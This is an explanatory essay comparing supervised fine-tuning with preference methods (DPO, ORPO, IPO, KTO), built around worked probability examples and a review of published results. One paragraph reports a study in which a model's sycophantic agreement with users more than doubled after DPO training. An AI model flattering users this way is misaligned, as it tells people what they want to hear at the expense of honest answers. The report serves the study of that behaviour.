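# Can supervised fine-tuning teach preferences that next-token prediction does not capture?

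## Next-token prediction, fine-tuning and preference data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on examples of the text its developers want from it. The model is a neural network that first learns to predict how passages of text continue, in a much longer stage called pretraining. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers piece by piece.

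However, much of what people know about good answers lies in their ability to compare them. They can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, often when they could not have written either. Preference optimisation methods train models on these choices. They cost more than SFT and are harder to get right. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that many companies doubted they needed these methods after Alpaca and other early open imitations of ChatGPT came out in 2023, and that a popular phrase at the time was "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" (instruction tuning is another name for SFT). Lambert thinks the evidence has since clearly contradicted this claim, but that does not settle which preferences SFT fails to teach, or why.

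### Tokens, probabilities and the SFT loss

A model handles text in tokens. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines a token as "a word or part of a word". At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. To generate text, a program samples one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The text a model produces in answer to a prompt is a completion. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

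P(completion | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Long products of small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a completion is zero if the model is certain to produce it, and more negative the less likely the completion is.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the target is "It's Canberra.", which we treat as three tokens for simplicity: "It's", "Canberra" and the full stop. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the completion has probability 0.18. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.693, −0.916 and −0.105, which add up to −1.715. The SFT loss is the negative of this sum, 1.715. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss across all the examples. If the probability of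 "Canberra" doubled to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the loss would fall to 1.022.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining. Lambert lists the differences, which apart from the data are mostly minor implementation details. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict users' questions. Batches are smaller, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is typically ten to a hundred times lower. The effect is still large. Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model might continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz sheet, whereas a fine-tuned one answers "Paris" and stops.

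The word "Sydney" does not appear in the loss for the Australian example. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the probability of "Canberra" must lower the total probability of the other tokens. But the loss is the same whether that probability comes from "Sydney", "Melbourne" or an irrelevant word.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected one. In the classic set-up, a paid annotator reads two completions and compares them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. For training, researchers commonly keep only which completion the annotator preferred.

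Developers can also use programs to produce preference pairs. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert also describes a method for prompts with a checkable condition, such as a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer runs a model once with the condition in the prompt and once without it, then uses the second poem as the rejected completion.

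"Chosen" means only that a completion beat the alternative. Lambert notes that both completions in a pair may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that annotators judge preferences under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, so reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. This matters more for SFT than for methods that use the whole pair, because SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen completion even if it was only the less bad of the two.

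The standard way to turn such choices into mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every completion has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of completion A beating completion B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two completions have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A completion whose reward is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95 per cent chance. Because each completion has a single score, the preference model cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

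Developers use it to fit a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns one number per completion. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the preferred completion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates completions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Later methods such as DPO and ORPO skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

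The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so adding ten to every reward leaves each predicted probability unchanged. However many comparisons annotators make, the model can therefore recover how much better one completion is than another, but not whether either is good.

A reward model also only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained heavily to maximise its score can start to repeat itself, switch languages suddenly or produce nonsense. Most RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

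The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over completions drawn from the first distribution, of each completion's log-probability under the first minus its log-probability under the second. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.51 with the fair coin first and 0.37 with the biased coin first. In RLHF, the first distribution is normally the model in training and the second is the reference model, a frozen copy that is most often the result of SFT. The penalty is therefore heavy when the model in training often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. For SFT, the training data come first and the model second. Lambert shows that the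 KL divergence in this order equals the SFT loss plus a constant that training cannot change.

### What it would mean to learn a preference

A developer can give a model demonstrations, which are texts to imitate, or comparisons, which show that one text is preferred to another. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a preference dataset treats the chosen completions as demonstrations and discards the rejected ones. The question is whether a model trained this way comes to favour better completions over worse ones as much as a model trained on the full comparisons.

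SFT is next-token prediction, and its loss has no term for the rejected text. But the choice of target answers can also convey a preference. Somebody picked the Canberra answer because it was better, and a model trained on thousands of answers picked for that reason may learn what they have in common.

Lambert contrasts SFT with RLHF partly by saying that SFT updates single tokens while RLHF trains on whole responses. This contrast can mislead, because the token terms in the SFT loss add up to the log-probability of the whole response. Lambert also notes that preference comparisons include examples of what to avoid, which is a firmer difference.

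Suppose, then, that a model has been through one kind of training or the other. Has it learned the preference? One could look at the absolute probability of the rejected completion and ask if it has fallen. One could look at the margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one, and ask if it has grown. Or one could let the model answer many prompts and count how often the answers are bad. These tests can disagree about the same model. Take invented figures for the Australian question, before and after SFT on "It's Canberra.":

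| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "It's Canberra." (chosen) | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Probability of "It's Sydney." (rejected) | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Margin | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Share of sampled answers that name Sydney, in any wording | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In this example, SFT mostly taught the model to open with "It's". The probability of that opening rose from 0.5 to 0.9, which made both completions more likely. After that opening, the probability of "Canberra" rose slightly and that of "Sydney" stayed at 0.3. Someone who tracks the rejected completion would report that the training backfired, because its probability nearly doubled. But the margin between the completions improved, and so did the share of sampled answers that were correct, because the other ways of naming Sydney became rarer. Three answers in ten are still wrong. All of these results are true, and much of the later dispute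 is between people who measured different rows of this table.

The margin is the natural counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model because both depend only on differences. It can therefore widen whether both completions become more likely or both become less likely.

A rise in the absolute probability of a rejected completion matters only to the extent that similar texts also become more likely. Real completions run to hundreds of tokens. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 10^90, so nobody will ever see the model produce it, before or after training.

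The count of bad answers is the most important measure because users see the sampled output. It also takes the most work, since somebody has to generate the completions and a judge (a program or model that stands in for a human rater) has to score them. The probability of a rejected completion and the margin are tempting substitutes because they need only one pass of the model over a fixed dataset.

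*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, through its training stages and measured how often it agreed sycophantically, going along with what the user seemed to want to hear. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and remained elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. DPO's loss falls as the margin between preferred and rejected answers grows, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no warning of this. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophancy than training only on pairs that matched a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's.

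### Where SFT sits in a training recipe

SFT is usually followed by preference training, a practice that goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, for which about 40 labellers wrote example answers and then ranked the model's outputs. Türkoğlu reports the compute used for the largest models in that project, in petaflop/s-days, as 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning. Preference training took about twelve times as much compute as SFT, though both took far less than pretraining. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels.

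Training recipes have multiplied since. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models stage by stage, lists OLMo 2 as going from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5 as using reinforcement learning before DPO and adding a final alignment stage. One line of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without SFT. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) replaces DPO with training against a reward model, which scores completions from the model being trained rather than relying on a fixed set of pairs. The leading commercial laboratories do not publish full details of their recipes.

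*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, describes the best-documented recent example. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages followed, one on selected documents and one on long ones. For the "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, SFT then used about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning generated by other AI models. The DPO stage used up to 200,000 pairs, each with a chosen completion from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and a rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. The team assumed that the stronger model's completion would usually be better, and no human compared the two. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

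At 32 billion parameters, DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9, and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed at about 85, while the score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, rose from 33.1 to 37.0. The score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions about form, fell from 83.9 to 80.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0. Repeated runs of one model vary by roughly 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.9 on IFEval, so neither the gain in programming nor the loss in instruction-following looks like noise.

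The team also tried further SFT in place of DPO, using reasoning from Qwen3 32B, but this made the model worse. The model improved when they paired Qwen3 32B's completions with worse ones and trained on the contrast. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation, and that the gap in quality between the two completions in a pair matters more than the quality of either.

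This is a direct hint that a preference comparison can contain information that the chosen response alone does not. However, the model had already been trained on more than two million demonstrations, and the result may not hold for a model trained on few. It does not isolate the effect of the rejected responses, because DPO, unlike SFT, also measures every change against a reference model.

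## The view that rejected completions must be penalised

The Olmo 3 team's model got worse when they gave it more good completions to imitate, but improved when they paired good completions with bad ones. A year earlier, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) had argued in *ORPO* that SFT makes unwanted completions more likely along with wanted ones, because nothing in its loss discourages them. They propose adding a penalty for unwanted completions, a method they call odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

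### The missing-penalty argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The SFT loss contains only the probabilities of the target tokens.
2. It therefore contains no penalty for a rejected completion.
3. As a result, SFT raises the probability of rejected completions along with that of chosen ones.
4. Developers do not want this, so they should add a penalty to the loss.

The first step is true by definition. The loss at each position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, with the target token's log-probability multiplied by one and every other token's by zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 49,999 of the terms are zero.

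Hong and colleagues qualify the second step themselves when they write that SFT gives no "direct" penalty. SFT does penalise the rejected completion indirectly, because raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers that of other tokens at the same position, probably including "Sydney". But this works only while the two completions share the same preceding text, as they do after "It's". If the rejected completion were "Sydney, of course", its later tokens would follow words that never appear in the targets, and no term in the loss would affect them even indirectly.

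The third step does not follow from the first two. Without a penalty, a rejected completion can become more likely, but something else has to raise its probability. The likely cause is that the same weights produce both completions, so an update that favours one polite, fluent reply tends to favour similar replies too. The third step is therefore an empirical claim that may hold only for some datasets.

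Whether the fourth step holds depends on what the developer measures. In the invented figures for the Australian question, the probability of the rejected completion nearly doubled while the share of wrong answers fell. A rise in that probability is harmful if the chosen completion does not become more likely than the rejected one, or if bad answers in general become more common.

### The OPT-350M pilot

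To test step three, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model with 350 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Each conversation ends in two replies, one that a person chose and one that they rejected. Hong and colleagues trained the model only on the chosen replies and recorded the average log-probability per token of both the chosen and the rejected replies during training.

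The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together over about 15,000 steps, within a range of roughly −2.5 to −2.2. This corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.08 at the bottom and 0.11 at the top. The two curves stayed close, and at times the rejected replies had the higher log-probability.

A rise of 0.3 per token multiplies the probability of a 100-token reply by about ten trillion, though the exact text remains far too improbable for any user to see. It is more worrying that the margin hardly moved. The model learned to write like the assistant in the dataset, but apparently learned little about which of the assistant's replies people liked.

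The dataset makes this result easier to get. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large language model wrote both replies in each HH-RLHF pair. The replies therefore share a format, a tone and much of their vocabulary, so any model that adapts to the chosen replies will also assign higher probability to the rejected ones. Hong and colleagues partly accept this explanation, since they see the joint rise as evidence both that SFT adapts the model to dialogue and that it lacks a penalty. However, they did not track any comparison text, such as replies from an unrelated source, which might have separated the two. They also did not count how often the trained model's own replies were bad. The pilot therefore supports step three for one small model and one dataset, and leaves step four open.

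### Unlikelihood training, the forerunner

The idea of adding a penalty to next-token prediction is older than the current preference methods. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to deal with a specific fault: language models of the time often repeated themselves. At each position, the developer lists some unwanted tokens, and the loss gains a term for each of them:

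unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p), summed over the unwanted tokens

An unwanted token adds 0.01 to the loss if its probability is 0.01, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.99. When the goal is to reduce repetition, the unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) also describes a version for whole passages, in which the model generates a continuation and the loss then penalises tokens that belong to repeated phrases. Training alternates equally between this penalty and ordinary prediction.

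*Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) gives the token-level method's loss as the ordinary prediction loss plus α times the unlikelihood loss, where the developer chooses the weight α for the task. ORPO's loss has the same form, but its negative examples come from a different source. The token-level method can catch repetition with a list of recent tokens, but nobody can write down a list of tokens that make an answer rude or false. ORPO instead uses a preference dataset, which supplies a whole rejected completion for each prompt.

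The penalty −log(1 − p) has almost no effect on whole completions, though, because its push on log p is proportional to p/(1 − p), which is practically zero for a text with a probability of 1 in 10^90. If the developer instead lowers the log-probability of the rejected completion directly, the push never fades, and the loss can keep falling forever as the completion becomes less likely. Later methods can be read as different ways of getting a useful push that eventually stops.

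### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the same goal as RLHF. For a given prompt, the developer wants a model that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference model:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(model, reference model)

The number β sets the price of moving away. If the reward r(y) of every completion y were known, the best possible model would be:

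P*(y) = P_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

P_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z is the sum of P_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible completions, which normalises the new probabilities so that they add up to one. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the KL divergence between the model and P*, minus log Z. Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is P*.

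Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1. The correct answer, "Canberra", has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of "Canberra" by e^2, or 7.4, and after normalising, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability of "Canberra" is almost 1. In both cases "Sydney" remains four times as likely as "Melbourne", because the two have equal rewards.

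In practice the formula is hard to use, since nobody can sum over all possible completions to find Z. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by turning it about and solving for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(P*(y) / P_ref(y)) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both completions answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and the term β × log Z cancels. This is the same property that lets a developer add ten to every reward without changing any predicted preference. What is left contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, and the developer can train the language model on it directly:

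DPO loss = −log σ(β × (change in chosen − change in rejected))

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, and each "change" is the completion's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty remains implicit in the method, because the loss measures every change from the reference model.

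DPO penalises an update that raises the log-probability of the rejected completion more than that of the chosen one. Changes in log-probability are measured here in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm: a rise of 2 nats makes a completion about 7 times as likely, and a rise of 5 nats about 148 times. At the start, neither completion has changed, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the chosen completion by 2 nats and the rejected one by 5. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − 5) = −0.3, and the loss rises to 0.85. Under SFT, the same update would count as an improvement of 2 nats.

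| Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | Change in SFT loss | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | +5 | −2 | 0.85 |
| +5 | +2 | −5 | 0.55 |
| −2 | −5 | +2 | 0.55 |

In the third row, the rejected completion has become seven times as likely, yet the DPO loss has fallen because the chosen completion's probability rose more. DPO penalises a rejected completion for gaining on the chosen one, not for becoming more likely, so it does not supply quite the penalty that step four of the missing-penalty argument requires. The loss is the same in the last row, where both completions have become less likely, which is how the penalty can end up lowering the chosen completion's probability as well.

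Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one, in equal measure. An update that directly lowers a completion's probability is called a negative gradient, and SFT has none for rejected completions. DPO weights each update by how wrong the model currently is about the pair. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 if the margin grows by 50 nats, leaving the pair with almost no further influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the language model degenerate, so the weight seems to be as necessary as the penalty.

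### The ORPO loss

DPO needs a reference model, and normally an SFT stage to produce it. Hong and colleagues wanted to do everything in one stage, starting from the pretrained model. Their loss is:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on the chosen completion + λ × odds-ratio loss

The odds-ratio loss compares the two completions. For each one, ORPO first takes the average log-probability per token and converts it back into a probability P. This makes long and short completions comparable, and it keeps P at an ordinary size when the probability of the whole text is astronomically small. The odds of a completion are P/(1 − P), and the loss is:

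odds-ratio loss = −log σ(log(odds of chosen / odds of rejected))

In the invented figures for the Australian question, the three-token completions "It's Canberra." and "It's Sydney." had probabilities of 0.18 and 0.14 before SFT, so P is 0.56 and 0.52. The odds are 1.30 and 1.08, and the odds-ratio loss is 0.61. After SFT the probabilities were 0.43 and 0.26, and the same calculation gives a loss of 0.45. The loss fell even though the rejected completion became nearly twice as likely, because ORPO, like DPO, penalises the rejected completion only relative to the chosen one.

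The gradient of the odds-ratio loss has two parts. One is a weight that shrinks towards zero as the chosen completion's odds pull ahead, much like the weight in DPO. The other is a contrast between the two completions, in which a factor of 1/(1 − P) multiplies the gradient of each log-probability. This factor is 1.1 when P is 0.1, 2 when P is 0.5, and 100 when P is 0.99, so it grows as P approaches one. In the preprint of March 2024, Hong and colleagues wrote that it amplifies the gradient when the probability is "low", which is the wrong way round. The published version has "high". (Both versions also drop a minus sign in the derivation, so the formula they print is the gradient with its direction reversed.)

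Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio over the probability ratio because they expected it to be gentler. They drew pairs of probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and showed that the log odds ratio spreads much more widely than the log probability ratio. A model can therefore satisfy the loss with a smaller difference between the completions' probabilities. At the probabilities in their pilot, around 0.1, the two ratios are nearly the same, so the simulation overstates the contrast. But their training runs support the choice. With the probability ratio, the rejected completions' log-probability quickly fell below −4 per token, whereas with the odds ratio this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

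ORPO also takes less compute than DPO. DPO runs both the model in training and the reference model on both completions, so each pair takes four forward passes, while ORPO needs two. On two A100 GPUs, one epoch on the UltraFeedback dataset took 5.5 hours with ORPO and 12.6 with DPO, not counting DPO's separate SFT stage.

### IPO: a penalty with a target

Other researchers agreed that rejected completions should affect training but thought that DPO used them badly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) begins with a pair in which one completion always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100 per cent chance of winning requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal model therefore gives the losing completion a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is.

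This case is common in real datasets. Most pairs are labelled only once, so one completion has won every recorded comparison, even if only 80 per cent of annotators would prefer it. DPO then keeps widening the margin throughout training. Standard RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the point that removing the reward model also removes this regularisation.

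Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the alternative from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the reward in the objective with the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one. The loss for each pair becomes a squared distance from a fixed target:

IPO loss = (change in chosen − change in rejected − 1/(2τ))²

The number τ plays the part of β. At 0.1, the target is 5 nats. A margin that has grown by 10 nats has the same loss as one that has not grown at all, so the model has a reason to stop. Suppose many annotators compare the same two completions, A and B. The two methods would then widen the margin in favour of A by these amounts:

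| Share of annotators who prefer A | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1 nat |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 3 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | no limit | 5 nats |

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which bases one of its training methods on IPO, adds that IPO can handle circular preferences because it does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

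IPO's fixed target can leave a trained model favouring the rejected completion. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target margin is the reference model's margin plus 1/(2τ). If the reference model favours the rejected completion by 8 nats and 1/(2τ) is 5, a model with a perfect IPO loss still favours the rejected completion by 3 nats, or a factor of about 20. Lowering τ raises the target, but it also loosens the restraint that was the reason for using IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on simple problems with a handful of actions, so their experiments do not settle how much this matters for language models.

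### KTO: a penalty without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, drop the pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label saying whether a completion is desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs up or down from a user. The name comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. For KTO, the gain is the change in a completion's log-probability since the reference model, and the reference point z is an estimate of how far the model has moved overall, measured by the KL divergence. With the default settings, the losses are:

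desirable: 1 − σ(β × (change − z))

undesirable: 1 − σ(β × (z − change))

In the earlier case, the chosen completion rises by 2 nats and the rejected one by 5. With β at 0.1 and z at zero, KTO's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.45 on the chosen completion and rises from 0.5 to 0.62 on the rejected one. Unlike DPO and ORPO, KTO penalises the rejected completion for rising above the baseline whatever happens to the chosen one. Of the methods here, it comes closest to applying the penalty that, according to the argument, is missing.

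The reference point, z, stops the model from gaining simply by shifting everything it writes. If an update makes desirable completions more likely in this way, z rises too and cancels the gain. Sampling enough text to measure z properly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with completions from other prompts in the same batch.

KTO's loss also flattens at both ends, so an example has almost no effect on training once its change lies far from z in either direction. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. KTO's flattening helps if the hardest examples are mislabelled, but hurts if they are the most important ones to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

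They compared the methods by training a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the SFT model scored 39.0. DPO raised the score to 40.0 and KTO raised it to 53.5, while ORPO lowered it to 36.5 (ORPO has since been retested). When they gave KTO's loss a shape closer to DPO's, KTO's score fell to 42.5. DPO and KTO learned from the same rejected completions, so at least on this test, the form of the penalty mattered far more than the decision to have one.

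KTO can also work with few good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after discarding up to 90 per cent of the desirable completions and giving the rest more weight, and KTO still did better than DPO on the full set. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to train reasoning models to be more factual, and cites its tolerance of unbalanced labels.

### How strong is the evidence for the penalty?

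Rafailov and colleagues ran an early direct comparison between SFT on chosen completions and a method that also uses the rejected ones. They started with a 6-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Further SFT on the chosen summaries in a preference dataset did not significantly improve it. After DPO on the full pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

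This fits the missing-penalty view, but there is another explanation. The summaries in the preference dataset came from a model trained similarly to the starting model. Even the chosen summaries were therefore close to what the starting model could already write, so imitating them could not improve it much. Better demonstrations might have improved it more.

The results for ORPO look more dramatic. Hong and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected completion. They then scored the models on AlpacaEval. In version 1.0, GPT-4 judges how often a model's answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Version 2.0 compares the model's answers with GPT-4's own.

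| Model | AlpacaEval 1.0 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.4 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT then DPO | 50.6 | 0.78 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), ORPO | 71.8 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B), RLHF | 71.3 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 (7B), ORPO | 81.3 | 9.44 |
| Zephyr β (7B), SFT then DPO | 90.6 | 10.99 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | 91.4 | 12.20 |

ORPO's most striking result is its 21-point lead over DPO on Phi-2, but the baselines were weak. The SFT model was trained for one pass through the data. The DPO model then had up to three passes, at five times the default learning rate that Rafailov and colleagues recommend, and its loss on held-out data was usually rising by the third. ORPO had up to ten passes, from which Hong and colleagues kept the best checkpoint. ORPO's loss includes the whole SFT loss, so the ORPO model may simply have had much more SFT. The paper does not include a run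 of SFT alone with ten passes and the same checkpoint selection, which would have shown how much the penalty contributed.

The Llama-2 baselines raise more doubt. Hong and colleagues say that their SFT and DPO versions of this model gave outputs that "could not be evaluated", and they take this as support for ORPO. But SFT alone had turned the first Llama into Alpaca, a usable assistant, the year before. If SFT on tens of thousands of good answers produces nothing a judge can score, that suggests a fault in the training run.

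The advantage is small against stronger models. Another team built Zephyr β from the same Mistral base, using SFT on 200,000 conversations followed by DPO. Mistral-ORPO-β leads it by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 1.0, where each score has a standard error of about one point. On MT-Bench, which tests longer exchanges, Zephyr scores 7.33 and Mistral-ORPO-β 7.32. It is still impressive that ORPO matched Zephyr with no separate SFT stage and much less data, but this is an argument about efficiency.

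Hong and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on small OPT models, with a reward model as the judge. ORPO's answers beat SFT's in 69 to 84 per cent of comparisons. ORPO won 42 per cent of comparisons against DPO on HH-RLHF at 125 million parameters, 49 per cent at 350 million and 71 per cent at 1.3 billion. The corresponding figures on UltraFeedback were 49, 51 and 58 per cent. The consistent wins over SFT are probably the paper's best evidence that the penalty has an effect, although the same difference in the number of passes applies here.

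Ethayarajh and colleagues got a less favourable result. In their first set of experiments, they trained models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with four preference methods, including DPO. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the texts that SFT would have used as targets. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, they found that the preference methods gave virtually no gain over SFT alone. They add that the gains might have been larger with better base models, or if the SFT data had been less similar to the preference data. All the models that Hong and colleagues trained had at most 7 billion parameters.

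The results hardest to reconcile with the argument come from the ORPO paper itself. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral with three values of λ, the weight on the penalty. At 0.5, the chosen completions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, which fits the argument. At 1.0, both became less likely, and the model did worse at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, though better at role-play and the humanities. At 0.1, the rejected completions' log-probability did not fall and stayed close to that of the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues used this setting for the Mistral models that matched Zephyr.

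## The view that well-chosen examples are enough

The SFT part of the loss may account for most of the performance of the ORPO models that matched Zephyr. If so, perhaps SFT can teach a preference through well-chosen examples, without a penalty. The mathematics supports this view better than one would expect from the missing-penalty argument.

### What SFT on the winners learns

Suppose a developer samples two completions from the model itself, asks a judge which is better, and fine-tunes the model on the winner. A completion can win as the first of the pair or as the second, so its probability among the winners is:

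P(y among winners) = 2 × P(y) × average win rate of y

The average win rate is the chance that y beats another completion drawn from the same model. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives the same formula up to a constant. SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model reproduces the distribution of its training data, so after a perfect fit the formula gives the model's new distribution.

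A completion that wins more than half of its comparisons therefore becomes more likely, and one that wins less than half becomes less likely, even though the loss has no term for the losing completions. Under these conditions, the third step of the missing-penalty argument is false. The change comes entirely from the judge's choices. If the developer picked from each pair by tossing a coin, every completion would win half of its comparisons on average, and the model would not change.

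In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible completions, a good one with a probability of 20 per cent and a bad one with 80 per cent. The good one wins 90 per cent of the pairs that contain both. Its average win rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, because it wins half the time against a copy of itself. One round of SFT on the winners raises its probability to 2 × 0.2 × 0.82, or about 33 per cent. The developer can then sample new pairs from the new model and repeat. The results can be compared with the KL-regularised optimum, from which DPO is derived. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 2.2.

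| Training | Probability of the good completion |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| SFT on winners, one round | 33% |
| SFT on winners, two rounds | 50% |
| SFT on winners, three rounds | 70% |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 | 69% |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 0.5 | 95% |

One round has the same effect as the KL-regularised optimum with β at about 3.3, a high setting that keeps the model very close to the reference model. With β at 0.1, the value in the earlier DPO examples, the model would almost always produce the good completion.

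So SFT on winners does learn the preference, but slowly. An average win rate cannot exceed one, so no completion can more than double its probability in a round. This limit matters little for a completion the model already produces one time in five, but a completion with a probability of one in a million needs at least 17 rounds to pass one in ten. The developer would first have to find that completion, and ten thousand pairs for the prompt have only a 2 per cent chance of containing it.

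### Choosing from more than two

The developer can speed this up by sampling more completions at a time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models the chooser by extending Bradley–Terry to K options, and shows that picking one of K samples multiplies a completion's probability by less than K. In the example, choosing from four raises the good completion's probability from 20 to 47 per cent in one round.

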